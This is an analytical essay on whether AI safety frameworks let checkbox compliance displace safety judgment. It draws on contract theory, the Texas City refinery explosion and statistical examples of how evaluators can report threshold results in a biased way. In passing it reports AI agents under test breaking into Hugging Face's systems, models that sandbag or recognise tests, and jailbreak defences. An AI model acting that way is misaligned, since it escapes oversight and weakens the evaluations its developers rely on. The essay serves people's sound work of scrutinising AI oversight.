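# How Checkbox Compliance Can Displace Safety Judgment Inside AI Developers

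## How safety frameworks work and what the charge against them is

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, which results require it to add safeguards, and who approves a release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. These policies cover the gravest risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

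Much of a framework is a list of tests to run, results to act on, and people who must approve. The charge against such lists is that completing them becomes the goal, and that staff then stop pursuing signs of danger that the list leaves out. This charge combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Separating them requires some knowledge of what people at an AI company do between training a model and releasing it.

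### From training to release

Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, makes a convenient example, because OpenAI described much of its testing as it went along.

OpenAI had chosen the risks long before Astra existed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for putting a risk on the company's main list: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (nobody could cause the harm as easily without such a model), and either instantaneous or irreversible. Three areas met them: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. Five more went onto a secondary research list, including sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Because a risk must be measurable, a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure stays off the main list however severe it might be.

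The developer then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something harmful. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices with biology, tested how well it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A developer's listed tests are the evaluations and checks it names in its framework.

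A model can fail such a test even when it has the ability being tested, for example because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few attempts. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability before they score it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a commitment to elicitation in only seven of twelve published frameworks (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, December 2025 edition). Elicitation is also getting harder. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

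Staff then compare the results with a threshold, the level of capability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to the summary in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Neither definition contains a number, so somebody has to decide whether a set of scores amounts to "meaningful" help.

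Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, but applying it still takes a lot of judgment. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to run at double its usual rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). The staff who apply the threshold have to estimate what progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

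OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that the company had concluded the night before, based on recent test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI called this assessment preliminary. *Path to Astra* reported that the company made the classification definite on September 1.

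Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the files that hold the trained model) from theft, and others limit what users can get the model to do. At OpenAI, the High level requires safeguards before release, and the Critical level also requires them during development. So OpenAI moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and paused any Astra work that fell short of the new requirements.

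The next stage is sign-off, the recorded approval by a named person or body that a required step is complete. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic document on how much risk the company's models pose. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board learns of the decision afterwards, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, in which case the board must also approve it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It adds that an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, under the oversight of a board committee.

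As a last step, developers usually publish a system card with each new model, reporting its test results. Anthropic also publishes a redacted Risk Report every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes numbered claims about the danger from misaligned models, then lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### How frameworks spread, and where they stand in late 2026

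METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year, and OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version on December 18. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original Anthropic policy as a ladder, with required protections at each level of capability and a promise to pause if Anthropic could not put them in place in time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more have joined since. By March 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, and it noted in a footnote that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. In an update to their report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025.

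Developers keep revising their frameworks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first drew up in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A separate document from OpenAI (2026) covers its legal duties. Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 in METR's December 2025 survey. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Version 3.4 of that policy took effect on July 8.

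*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its own AI research threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expects of future models, not on what it has seen from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

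Anthropic and OpenAI are also moving away from fixed lists. Anthropic now says that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. OpenAI has begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This makes the charge somewhat harder to assess. Staff can write an argument as mechanically as they fill in a form, but an argument gives a sceptical colleague more to challenge than a ticked box does.

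### The charge in five parts

The charge is that a developer can complete every step of its framework, honestly and on time, and still end up with less safety judgment than it would have had without the framework. Safety judgment here means that staff decide for themselves what looks dangerous and follow it up, even when no rule requires it. A framework might cause this loss in five ways.

1. Effort moves to the listed tests. Staff have a limited number of hours before a launch, and running, repeating and writing up the listed tests uses hours that somebody would otherwise have spent on a vaguer worry. Anyone who wants to show this has to find the useful work that stopped. If the company hired new people to run the tests, nothing moved.
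2. Staff read results to suit the threshold. Crossing it brings cost and delay, so the people who judge an ambiguous result lean towards the reading that keeps the model below the line. One sign would be that outsiders with no stake in the launch judge the same data more severely.
3. Unlisted warning signs have no owner. An unlisted warning sign is evidence of danger that no listed test registers. Several people may see it, each of them quite correct that it falls outside his or her assigned step.
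4. Staff care less. An outside rule, reward or penalty can change people's own reasons for acting, an effect known as motivation crowding. The claim is that someone who used to look for danger out of worry now looks because a procedure requires it, and stops where the procedure stops. Crowding can also strengthen a motive, so a study could find the reverse.
5. The record replaces the act. Each step leaves a document behind, and in time the document is what people set out to produce. This is checkbox compliance in its plainest form: staff complete the required steps for the sake of the record, whether or not the steps serve their purpose.

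A worried and conscientious team could still be biased towards reading its results generously the week before a launch. A gap in the division of labour can cause the problem of ownership without any change in people's motives. And even if the list names every danger, a record can replace the act it records if people run the listed tests as a formality.

OpenAI's 2023 framework listed the risk that models become dangerously good at changing people's minds. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and assigned it to its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political use and its investigations of misuse. A critic objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a developer has to track risks long before they become problems. Parts of OpenAI were still responsible for persuasion, so the charge depends on whether any of them still checks how close a new model comes to the old danger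 level, or only deals with abuse after it happens.

### Broken promises and weak promises

Two other complaints about frameworks are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that a company has openly broken a commitment. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, and had then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without doing so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the promise, and later that its current policy does define the capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete noted that the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise were still missing. This dispute is about whether a company kept its commitments, and comparing the documents can mostly settle it.

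The other complaint is that frameworks require too little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, found the structure improved but objected that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi called the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and concluded that everything now depends on trusting Anthropic to do what it thinks is right.

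Strengthening a weak safety framework can make checkbox compliance more likely to displace judgment. Critics of weak frameworks want specific tests, firm numbers and binding consequences. If the charge is sound, these features pull attention towards the checklist and give the company more to lose when a threshold is crossed. A looser policy leaves staff more room for judgment but gives outsiders less to hold the company to. So a developer that answers the critics of weak frameworks might strengthen the case of those who warn about checkbox compliance.

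### What would count as evidence

Since this failure can occur with every step completed, the usual checks can miss it. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year and states that the review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass even if all five parts of the charge were true. Anthropic also lets staff report noncompliance with the policy, anonymously if they like, but an employee who sees a danger that breaks no rule has no noncompliance to report. The policy gives employees other opportunities to raise concerns, since colleagues review draft Risk Reports for gaps in the analysis and at least 200 employees receive the final text without redactions. Only evidence from inside the company could show whether people use those opportunities to raise worries that no test covers.

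The most direct evidence for the charge would be a dated record showing that someone warned colleagues about a danger and that they dropped the matter because no listed test covered it. Records of useful investigations that a team abandoned to make room for required tests would also support it. An accident alone is much weaker evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but it is relevant to the charge only if someone foresaw the danger and the framework gave them or their managers a reason not to pursue it.

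The best evidence on the other side would be that staff pursued more warnings after their company adopted a framework than before. A raw count isn't enough, because models have grown more capable over the same years and give more cause for alarm. The share of warnings that somebody followed up is a better measure, but it should be read together with the number raised, because the share can look excellent if staff have stopped noticing problems.

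Anthropic argues the opposite, calling the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap a "forcing function" for work that commercial priorities would otherwise crowd out. One goal was to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' findings from April to September. The public deadline may well have sped up that work. But meeting the goal doesn't show what the same people would have investigated if it hadn't been on the list.

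## How measured tests draw effort away from unmeasured work

Economists who study pay have long asked what people would have done with their time if a goal had not been on their list. Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a mathematical model in which the opponents can be right. The model also gives a way to think about safety staff who divide their days between listed tests and vaguer worries.

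### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employer who wants two things from one worker and can measure only one of them. The worker divides attention between the two tasks, and the strain of working depends only on the total, so extra effort on one task makes effort on the other more taxing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker on a fixed wage will happily do a certain amount of work and needs a reward only to do more.

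The employer pays a wage w = αx + β. Here β is fixed pay, x is the measured result, which includes some random error, and α is what the worker earns for each extra unit of x. The employer chooses the size of α.

One of the paper's examples is a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time. Courtesy, attention to detail and good advice are much harder to measure, but the job is worthless without them. If α, the bonus for punctuality, is zero, the builder does the amount of work he is comfortable with and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he goes along with what the homeowner wants. If α is even slightly above zero, only hours spent on speed raise his pay, so he spends them all on speed. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even though punctuality is valuable and the homeowner can measure it.

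This complete switch happens because the two tasks compete hour for hour. A more general version of the model lets them compete only in part. If measurement of the first task is exact, the best reward in that version works out as:

α = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The term d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The paper writes d as C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio taken from the worker's cost of effort. The employer should reward measured work at its own value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. When d is large, the best reward can be zero or negative. When d is negative, because doing one task makes the other easier, the employer should reward measured work at more than its own value.

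At an AI developer, the measured task is running the listed tests, since anyone can check whether a team has finished them. The unmeasured task is following up on anything that looks odd. Developers presumably don't pay evaluators by the test, but completing the list leads to an approved launch, which is also a reward. The first part of the charge against safety frameworks is, here, a claim that d is large.

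The paper's evidence comes from pay contracts. Electronics firms, for example, were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents on commission, when it was hard to measure what each salesperson sold. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern only shows which contracts firms chose. It doesn't show that a reward shifted anyone's attention.

### A worked example

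Some illustrative numbers show how much harm a shift of effort might do. Suppose that a safety team's work reduces risk by this amount:

risk reduction = 6√L + 8√U

L is the number of staff-days spent on listed tests, and U is the number spent on unlisted work. The square roots give each kind of work diminishing returns, so four days on listed tests achieve only twice as much as one day. The 8 makes unlisted work somewhat more productive than listed work, which biases the example in favor of the charge.

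With 100 days, the team does best by spending 36 on listed tests and 64 on unlisted work, which scores 6 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 100. At that split, one more day would add the same amount to the score whether the team spent it on listed tests or unlisted work.

Now suppose that launches depend on the listed tests, so staff treat listed work as if it were worth double. They divide their time to maximize 12√L + 8√U, which gives about 69 days to listed tests and 31 to unlisted work. Under the true formula, this split scores about 94. The team has cut its unlisted work by more than half but lost only about 6 percent of its protection, because the listed tests also reduce risk and the team now spends much more time on them.

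The comparison changes again if the company would have spent fewer than 100 days on safety without a framework. Suppose it would have spent 50, perfectly divided.

| Situation | Listed days | Unlisted days | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No framework, 50 days, best split | 18 | 32 | 71 |
| Framework, 100 days, best split | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Framework, 100 days, listed work valued double | 69 | 31 | 94 |
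| Framework, 100 days, almost all listed | 98 | 2 | 71 |

A framework that doubles safety time therefore does much better, at 94 against 71, even though it skews work toward listed tests. Unlisted work takes up a much smaller share of the team's time than before, but it still gets 31 days, down from 32. The framework keeps its advantage until about 98 of the 100 days go to listed tests, which would require staff to value listed work at more than nine times its worth.

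A framework that adds little safety time looks worse. If a company would have spent 100 well-divided days on safety work without a framework, and the framework leads staff to value listed work double, the framework has to add 12 or 13 days to make up for the skew. Its value therefore depends heavily on how much safety work the developer would do without it, which outsiders can only guess.

The formula also lets a large amount of listed work make up for missing unlisted work, so 100 days of listed tests and nothing else still score 60. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder example, the same neglect scores zero. If a catastrophe comes from a danger that no listed test can detect, the builder example is the better model, and the 98-day figure is far too high.

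### What Karnofsky saw at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He led the rewriting of the policy for version 3.0. When Anthropic published it in February 2026, he wrote a long account, in a personal capacity, of how the earlier versions had affected the company's work.

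Karnofsky argues that a policy that demands a lot of work for a modest gain in safety can backfire. Much of the work falls on the people who care most about safety, and they "risk being diverted from what should be their top priorities" to compliance. He adds that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may try hard to meet its letter and lose sight of its spirit. He presents both points as general hazards, without examples, but elsewhere he says that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's safety work every day.

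Karnofsky's most concrete case is computer security. Anthropic's policy required stronger security for more capable models, and in practice the company concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights, mainly a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which makes very large files harder to steal. He calls the effect on security a mix of success and failure. He thinks it was good that Anthropic built up its security capacity faster, and that the data limit was a reasonable, though debatable, bet. He is less sure that model weights should have come first, and he worries that these priorities "may have caused us to underinvest" in the unglamorous side of security, meaning many small improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. The multitask model predicts this shift of effort, but the evidence here is one insider's hedged suspicion, with no figures for how anyone spent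 their time.

His counterexample is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have reached its current level of protection without something very like the policy. The defence relies on classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. He says researchers gave them priority largely because of the policy. Besides building the classifiers, the company needed engineers to fit them into the live product and keep their running costs low, other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partner companies that host its models to run the same checks. These people had different managers and different views about what was dangerous, but he says they all knew from the policy that the goal was official.

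In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy for the classifiers. The company says it developed them to meet its own standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. It mentions no diverted staff or neglected security work, so Karnofsky is the only source for the claim of harm.

The success of the jailbreak defences doesn't settle whether the policy drew effort away from unmeasured work. Karnofsky writes that he is "pretty uncertain" whether the defences were worth all the energy they received. He can't see what the same people would have produced without the policy.

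Karnofsky also noticed that how strongly a goal motivates people depends on whether they think they can reach it. The jailbreak target was hard but achievable, and people worked urgently towards it. The next safety level seemed to require protecting model weights against government-backed attackers, and he saw no way to do that within a couple of years without more or less halting development. The urgency disappeared, and the options seemed to be long shots or gradual improvement. The multitask model doesn't capture this effect, because its reward rises steadily with measured work.

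Karnofsky expects the public goals in the new Frontier Safety Roadmap to motivate staff even without the old promise to pause, since people who miss them will know that "leadership will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect this". If he is right, the new goals can pull effort away from other work just as the old requirements did. He accepts that good goals are hard to choose, and asks whether very strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many.

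Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, so he had a reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. But some of the criticism falls on him, because he had helped promote the original approach and takes responsibility for having stressed the protection of model weights. His praise for the jailbreak work needs the same caution, because he credits that work to a public goal backed by the company's leaders, and the Roadmap keeps that kind of goal. He also describes pressure on judgments about how risky a model is, which is a separate problem from how staff spend their time.

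### Texas City

An explosion at the BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 on March 23, 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, describes it in *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. While starting up a unit, workers overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Emergency valves opened and sent the liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the stack and caught fire. Everyone who died was in or near contractors' trailers, some of which were as close as 121 feet to the unit.

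Refineries distinguish between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can blow up part of a plant. Minor injuries happen often enough for managers to track a meaningful rate from year to year, but major explosions are so rare that a plant can go years without one while its equipment decays.

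At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine all five of its US refineries. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) found that BP had emphasised personal safety in recent years and greatly improved it, but had not emphasised process safety. BP took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". The panel found apparent complacency about serious process risks at all five refineries.

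The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. A CSB investigator quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* said that OSHA had done only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

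The measured kind of safety improved at BP while the less measured kind suffered, and there are at least two explanations. In the multitask explanation, effort moved to whatever BP counted. In the other, the injury rate misled BP's managers, who would have spent more on process safety if they had known how bad it was. The Baker Panel's findings support the second explanation more directly. However, a better measure helps only if someone with authority believes it, and BP apparently did not understand or accept what some of the process safety figures it already tracked showed about the risk of a major accident.

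The panel did find signs of competition for time. BP's head office had ordered so many well-meant programmes that refinery staff were overloaded, and what the panel called "initiative overload" may have weakened process safety. The panel also objected that BP's safety audits focused on whether the required systems existed and paid too little attention to whether they worked. The CSB's final report, from March 2007, has a section headed "Check the box" in its analysis of BP's failure to focus on major hazards.

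A lack of resources also contributed. The CSB found that BP had cut the refinery's budget despite serious safety problems, and that the cuts affected maintenance shutdowns, fire drills and training. Some workers in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. In the worked example, this lack of resources corresponds to having too few total days, which no split between listed and unlisted work would fix. The Baker Panel was not asked to find the cause of the explosion, and it could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

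Refiners and chemical companies responded by measuring more. At the CSB's suggestion, they developed a standard set of process-safety indicators, published in 2010, some for national reporting and others for use inside each plant. This makes sense in the multitask model, because measuring a neglected task keeps it from losing effort to tasks that are measured better. It works for leaks and overdue inspections because engineers already know that these come before explosions. AI developers can write similar indicators for dangers they already understand, but not for dangers nobody has thought of.

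The comparison with AI is also limited because BP measured the wrong kind of harm, whereas dangerous-capability evaluations are aimed at the most serious harms. An AI developer would still repeat BP's mistake if it took good results on the listed tests as evidence that the unlisted dangers were small.

### What the model leaves out

In the homeowner example, a builder with no bonus doesn't care how he divides his time, but safety researchers often do. Someone who has lost sleep over a strange result will keep investigating it even when a listed test is due. In the worked example, if launch pressure makes staff value listed work double, but their own worries make them value unlisted work double too, the two effects cancel and the split returns to 36 and 64. This helps only if the worry lasts, and required procedures might weaken it.

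Such motives also affect how a company should design jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting tasks by how easy they are to measure, so that one person does the measurable work for strong rewards and another does the rest for weaker rewards and with a somewhat lighter load. For an AI developer, this would mean one team for the listed tests and another for open-ended investigation. But they warn that their model "caricatures" the problem of job design, since some tasks, such as working fast and working carefully, can't always be separated. In a later model, Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, found that firms have less reason to narrow people's jobs when workers hold moral standards of their own. He also found that the case for narrow jobs weakens as tasks become closer substitutes, the opposite of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. So theory doesn't settle whether a developer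 should separate the two kinds of work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also acknowledge that the simple version of their model rules out tasks that help each other, but listed tests can help unlisted work. A researcher who reads hundreds of a model's answers for a required evaluation may notice something that the evaluation doesn't score. Karnofsky found that compiling Anthropic's 2025 report on how its safeguards met its own standard showed where the biggest weaknesses were. In cases like these, d is negative, and requiring more listed work also produces more unlisted work.

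The model also assumes that the employer wants both tasks done and knows what each is worth. Safety frameworks exist partly because outsiders doubt that AI companies want both done. Nobody at an AI company knows what each task is worth either, and the true numbers could be 6 and 8, or 6 and 80. The value of unlisted work depends on dangers that haven't been discovered, and a team can estimate it only by doing some of that work.

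### How staff time could test the model

To find out whether listed tests displace other safety work at an AI developer, a researcher would need to know how many staff-days went to each before and after the list changed. Shares of staff time would be misleading, because the share spent on unlisted work can fall by half while the staff-days stay the same, as they nearly do in the worked example. The researcher would also need the total staff-days spent on safety, since new hires may have taken on the listed tests.

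Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite offers one chance to test this. If the old requirements had pulled engineers away from ordinary security, the records should show them spending more days on it afterwards. But the new Roadmap also covers ordinary security, so an increase might only mean that the work had moved onto a list. A cleaner comparison would use an area that neither version of the policy names.

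Listed work presumably peaks in the weeks before a release, so a researcher could also take every unlisted investigation that was open a month beforehand and check what became of it. If staff paused the investigations and resumed them after the release, the tests only delayed them. If many of them ended with no finding and no stated reason, that would be good evidence that the tests displace unlisted work.

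Counting days still doesn't measure what evaluators achieved in them. In the worked example, when staff value listed work double, the last day they spend on unlisted work reduces risk twice as much as the last day they spend on listed tests. A developer could look for a gap like this by freeing randomly chosen evaluators from listed tests for one week a month and having a reviewer grade everything they find without knowing which week each problem came from. Because serious dangers are rare, an evaluator could use six free weeks well and still find nothing, so the comparison would need many people and many months before a null result meant much.

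## Thresholds that are costly to cross and how test results are read

A safety team can divide its time perfectly between listed tests and other work and still misjudge a model, because someone has to interpret the results. The people who interpret them also know how much a crossed threshold would cost the company.

### The choices between a model and a verdict

A developer that wants to know whether a new model gives novices meaningful help with making a biological weapon can quickly test the model with written questions, or it can spend months on a laboratory trial comparing novices who have access to the model with novices who don't. A model might look dangerous on the questions but make little difference in the laboratory.

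For elicitation, the team decides how many attempts the model gets at each task, which tools it can use, and how long to spend improving the instructions before accepting a result. In scoring, the team has to decide whether a laboratory plan with one wrong step counts as a failure, whether a refusal shows that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it was trained to decline, and whether to keep a question whose official answer looks wrong.

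The team also needs a rule that turns a score into "crossed" or "not crossed". The rule might use the average run or the best run, and it might count one result above the threshold as enough or require the same result from several tests. It also has to cover scores so close to the threshold that random error could have put them on either side.

Even with only two reasonable options at each of these four points, there are 16 ways to get from the model to a verdict, and a competent evaluator could defend any of them.

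### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and a model's true score, meaning its average over a very large number of well-run tests, is 52. Individual results vary randomly around the true score with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds fall between 48 and 56. The model is only half a standard deviation above the threshold, so a single honest test has a 31 percent chance of producing a score below 50.

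Suppose the team runs three variants of the test. One gives the model more attempts, another drops the disputed questions, and the third uses a different grader. If their errors are independent, the model has a 69 percent chance of scoring above 50 on each variant and a 0.69³, or 33 percent, chance of doing so on all three. In the other 67 percent of cases, it scores below 50 on at least one, so a team that reports its lowest result will clear the model even though it has crossed the threshold. The team can do this without lying, because the number it reports is real and the method behind it is defensible.

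The same bias can arise without anyone deliberately picking the lowest result. A team could run one variant and accept the result if it comes in below 50. If it comes in above 50, the team might reasonably worry that something went wrong, since a mistaken crossing would be expensive, and run a second variant, then a third if the second is also above 50. This procedure also clears the model 67 percent of the time, because the team stops at the first result below 50. Each extra check looks diligent, but the bias comes entirely from rechecking only the unwelcome results.

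Other rules give very different error rates. The table compares the model at 52, which has crossed the threshold, with a model at 48, which hasn't.

| How the team reaches its verdict | Model at 52 wrongly cleared | Model at 48 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 31% | 31% |
| Lowest of three tests | 67% | 3% |
| Average of three tests | 19% | 19% |
| Highest of three tests | 3% | 67% |
| One test, and the model is cleared only if it scores below 43.4 | 2% | 87% |

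Averaging three tests takes the same work as reporting the lowest result, and it cuts the chance of wrongly clearing the model from 67 percent to 19 percent. The problem is therefore reporting the lowest result, not running several variants.

The last row changes the burden of proof. The team clears a model only if its score is so low that a model exactly at the threshold would score that low just 5 percent of the time. This rule is hard to game, because even if the team runs three variants and reports the lowest score, it clears the model at 52 only about 5 percent of the time. But with a single test, it flags the harmless model at 48 nearly nine times out of ten. A developer can use this rule to guard against its own bias only if it can accept many false alarms.

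The example assumes that the three variants' errors are independent, but variants of the same test share many of their errors. If half of the error variance is common to all three, reporting the lowest score clears the model about 54 percent of the time, not 67. The example also treats errors as equally likely in both directions. In capability tests they probably lean towards scores that are too low, because weak elicitation can easily hide an ability, while little besides memorised answers or lucky guesses will make a weak model look strong. If errors do lean that way, the lowest score is the least trustworthy, and even a single honest test is somewhat biased towards clearing the model.

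### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it reported that fixed thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but staff could not tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either.

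Quick tests could no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, so Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that the company has replaced the tested model with a more powerful one by the time they finish.

This is worse than the uncertainty in the worked example, where the team can reduce random error by repeating the test and averaging the results. Repeating a written biology exam a hundred times would give a very precise score, but it wouldn't show how much the model helps a novice at a laboratory bench. Somebody has to judge how the exam score relates to that help, and the team can't calculate a standard deviation for that judgment.

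In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of the change, Karnofsky writes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". He had hoped that companies would reach such a line early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. He now expects a long period in which a company can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor convince outsiders that it is high.

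### Pressure over the verdict

Under the old policy, the higher thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research triggered the security requirement that Karnofsky thought Anthropic couldn't meet in time without more or less halting development. He writes that if staff had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, they could have done extreme damage to the company with little visible benefit to the public.

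Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He felt similar pressure to declare that Anthropic's safeguards were on track to be strong enough, a separate judgment that also leaves room for interpretation. Even at the third safety level, which Anthropic had spelled out in some detail, staff disagreed about what the company's own security standard required. Some thought the company had to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets the looser reading even without its limit on how fast data can leave its systems, but he calls the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available. Whether the company complied therefore depended on which reading it adopted.

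Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic actually made any unreasonable calls. He was close to the decisions, so his opinion is some evidence, but it can't settle the matter. In the worked example, every call is reasonable, yet the team clears a dangerous model twice as often as it would with one test. Someone who took part in such calls would remember them as reasonable. To find the bias, someone would have to look at the variants the team ran and didn't report, or compare what the team did after unwelcome results with what it did after welcome ones. Karnofsky's account shows that there was a motive for such bias at Anthropic, although he had an interest in stressing that motive because he advocated the new policy. His account doesn't show that the bias occurred.

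Commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the LessWrong user aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause creates pressure to misrepresent the risk, that should call Anthropic's ability to govern itself into question. Karnofsky answered that people regularly feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and that this doesn't discredit the organisations they work for. He added that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. That makes the company look better, but it also makes the problem harder to detect, because an evaluator's private hope for a low score leaves no record, whereas pressure from an executive might leave an email.

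### What crossing has cost

Developers do sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold, or act as though it had. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it put its third-level safeguards into effect. It acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, not because it had shown that the model was dangerous. This is the burden-of-proof rule in the last row of the table. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic kept the safeguards, even though the effort may have gone into a false alarm.

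OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra, which it restricted as soon as it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September 2026 Astra became the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Evidence is easier to interpret in cybersecurity than in biology, and leaves less room for a self-serving reading, because a model that breaks into a well-defended system has demonstrated the ability and testers can check the break-in.

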